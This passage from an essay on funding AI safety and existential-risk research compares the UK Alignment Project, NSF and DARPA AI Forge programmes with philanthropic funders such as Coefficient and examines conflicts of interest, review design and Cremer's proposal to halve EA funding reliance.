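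The public may still get fair value from this arrangement. The NSF was free to refuse, and the donor's money may have helped create a programme that wouldn't otherwise have existed. Berger defended private philanthropy on the grounds that it can support good causes before they are popular, and a joint programme is one way to move such a cause to public funding. The NSF also barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking any part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators. This rule stopped the donors' staff from steering money to their own projects, but it did not affect the choice of topics.

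In the Alignment Project, companies could also affect the choice of projects. The institute warned applicants that some funders might add their own scoring. A for-profit applicant could receive venture capital in exchange for shares, while a university would get a grant. The programme is therefore partly a single application route to several funders, each of which may have its own reasons for favouring a project. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were involved from the beginning. OpenAI's involvement became public on the day the government announced the awards, five months after applications closed, so OpenAI is unlikely to have influenced the topics.

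All four companies sell advanced AI or the computing power it runs on, and they gain much more from research that makes AI systems easier to trust than from research that gives governments reasons to stop a product. None of this shows that any of them blocked or favoured a particular grant.

When the UK government launched its programme, it argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to using AI and help keep Britain's "competitive edge". DARPA says it wants to ensure that "American AI dominance" rests on secure and reliable systems. According to the web page for DARPA's *AI Forge* programme, AI companies can use the programme to build their credibility in national security and help shape how future systems are checked. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, some people in the AI safety community call the programme a crucial step towards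 getting alignment research into government and military use.

Public money may not bring in the entirely new judges that some critics hoped for, because the same small circle of experts can both advise funders and run organizations that receive grants. The UK AI Security Institute lists seven advisers who guide the Alignment Project's direction and research focus. They include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a major Coefficient grantee, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero was among the project's 60 winners. Advisers don't choose the grants, however, and the institute considers conflicts of interest during assessment. LawZero could well have won even if Bengio weren't an adviser.

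### Review at arm's length

The British government used a cleaner arrangement for an earlier set of grants, in which the UK AI Security Institute left the assessment to two established public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. The grants were for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society relies on as AI enters them. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. Twenty projects won up to £200,000 each, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

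Companies and philanthropies could pay into a pool run by a research council. They would agree on a broad subject, and the council would write the detailed call, pick the reviewers and make the awards. Contributors would see the results but would not score proposals themselves. To limit their influence on the subject as well, the council could reserve part of the pool for proposals on any risk, including risks the contributors had not thought of.

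Leaving the scoring to general reviewers would probably reduce both funding and expertise. A company that can't score projects has less reason to join, and without the extra £12 million the Alignment Project would have been little more than half its size. General reviewers may also know less about alignment than the institute's researchers. As a compromise, specialists could comment on technical merit, while the contributors' own staff stay out of both the scoring and the final decision.

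Funders can still be too cautious when they use outside reviewers. Applications to the Alignment Project had to pass all five criteria, so a project that looked brilliant but barely feasible would fail. Switzerland's draw wouldn't help such a project either, because it only chooses among near-ties. In the S-process, one enthusiastic recommender could have gotten it funded.

There are also few safeguards against harmful projects. None of the five criteria covers whether the results could help someone cause harm, although the institute accepts research on new threats. Sponsors do discuss possible risks with shortlisted teams, and funders can limit publication case by case. AI Forge expects winners to share their work under permissive open-source licences. This gives the public a good return on its money, but research on poisoning an AI system's training data can help attackers as much as defenders.

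### Who can't use public money

Public grants have a reputation for being slow, and the evidence is mixed. The Alignment Project planned to give full applicants a decision about two months after the September 2025 deadline for first proposals. It announced the winners in February 2026, more than five months after that deadline, though they may have heard earlier. SFF's applicants waited about as long in 2026, but Coefficient needed only twelve days for one $10 million grant.

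A small organisation may find the payment rules harder to manage. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly, after the work is done. A £450,000 grant spread evenly over a year comes to £37,500 a month. If each payment arrives two months late, the organisation has to cover £75,000 from its own funds. A university can easily do that, but a new nonprofit may need a private donor before it can accept the public money.

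Public research money is also harder to get without an institution. The Alignment Project is open to independent researchers but usually pairs them with an organisation that receives and manages the grant. Lead applicants need an employment contract, so most PhD students can't lead a project. Career changers without a research record are unlikely to win funding. The NSF and AI Forge accept proposals only from institutions. None of these programmes is set up to pay an individual $7,200 for five weeks of research, as a regrantor can.

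Advocacy is even harder to fund with public money. The Alignment Project forbids grantees to spend its money on lobbying, and the two American programmes pay only for research. Governments have good reasons not to pay people to lobby them. But if public funders took over funding much of the technical research, groups that campaign for stricter laws or a halt to AI development would depend on private donors as much as before.

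### Centres and risks beyond AI

All three programmes fund fixed-term projects rather than an existential-risk centre's general running costs. The Alignment Project covers rent and administration only as far as a project needs them, and it excludes training and equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends. A centre can use such grants to employ researchers for a year or two, but not to offer them long-term jobs or let them pursue ideas that no call for proposals covers.

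Public support for such centres is therefore harder to trace than private gifts. The sums that Cremer and Kemp listed for the main centres came from private donors, but their list doesn't cover all of the centres' income or show how much of it was public.

For risks other than AI, it is hard even to decide which public grants to count. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to a UK parliamentary committee by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, describes the Cambridge centre's work, which includes pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and the resilience of food and power systems. It argues that a hazard becomes catastrophic through the systems it disrupts and the failure to contain it. A study of how diseases spread, or of which crops survive a sudden cold spell, could therefore reduce existential risk even if its public funder classed it as medicine or agriculture. Counting only grants that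 mention existential risk would miss such studies, while counting all medical and agricultural research would greatly overstate the public contribution.

The AI programmes don't fill that gap. Research on controlling AI models won't help feed people after a nuclear war, and a public funder that responds to whichever technology is getting attention may neglect vulnerabilities common to many disasters.

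### Halving the reliance on EA money

In *EA Structural Reforms*, Cremer asks every EA institution to cut its reliance on EA funding by 50% within five years, so that it would have to convince people outside the movement that its work is good and relevant. This is one of the reforms Cremer was fairly sure about.

Public money on the present scale could replace only a small part of Coefficient's AI safety funding. Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, so replacing half of that would take about $205 million a year. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million), the NSF's planned $20 million and ten AI Forge projects at the first cycle's cap total $71 million. Spread over the four years from 2023 to 2026, that is about $18 million a year, or 9% of what is needed. This estimate is generous because it counts the private contributions as public money, assumes ten AI Forge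 awards that nobody has announced, and ignores that most of the money goes to universities rather than to EA institutions.

A single organisation would also struggle to halve its reliance on EA donors through Alignment Project grants. Suppose a research group spends $3 million a year and gets 90% of it from EA donors. To reduce that share to 45%, it would need another $1.35 million a year from other sources. An average Alignment Project grant is worth about $600,000, so if each lasted a year, the group would have to win two or three every year. At the first round's success rate, that would take about 30 applications a year. Even if a quarter of its applications succeeded, it would need to submit nine a year. The Alignment Project is not currently accepting applications.

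The target also makes no distinction between outside funders. The quickest way to meet it may be to take money from AI companies or from the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026. A group that studies the dangers of OpenAI's models might then be less independent than it was with Coefficient's money. Halving reliance on Coefficient would do more good if no replacement funder became too large or had a stake in the group's conclusions.

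These problems weaken the case for Cremer's target of half more than the reason for it. Even one modest public grant requires a group to persuade reviewers who may not share its assumptions. Existing funders could therefore ask their larger grantees to apply regularly for outside money, without requiring it to make up half their budgets.

But small grants can't pass the test Lewars proposed, which is whether anyone else could take over as majority funder if the main one left. Manifund reports that Coefficient has granted Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Replacing that funding for this one organisation would take about $35 million a year, nearly as much as the Alignment Project's entire first round.
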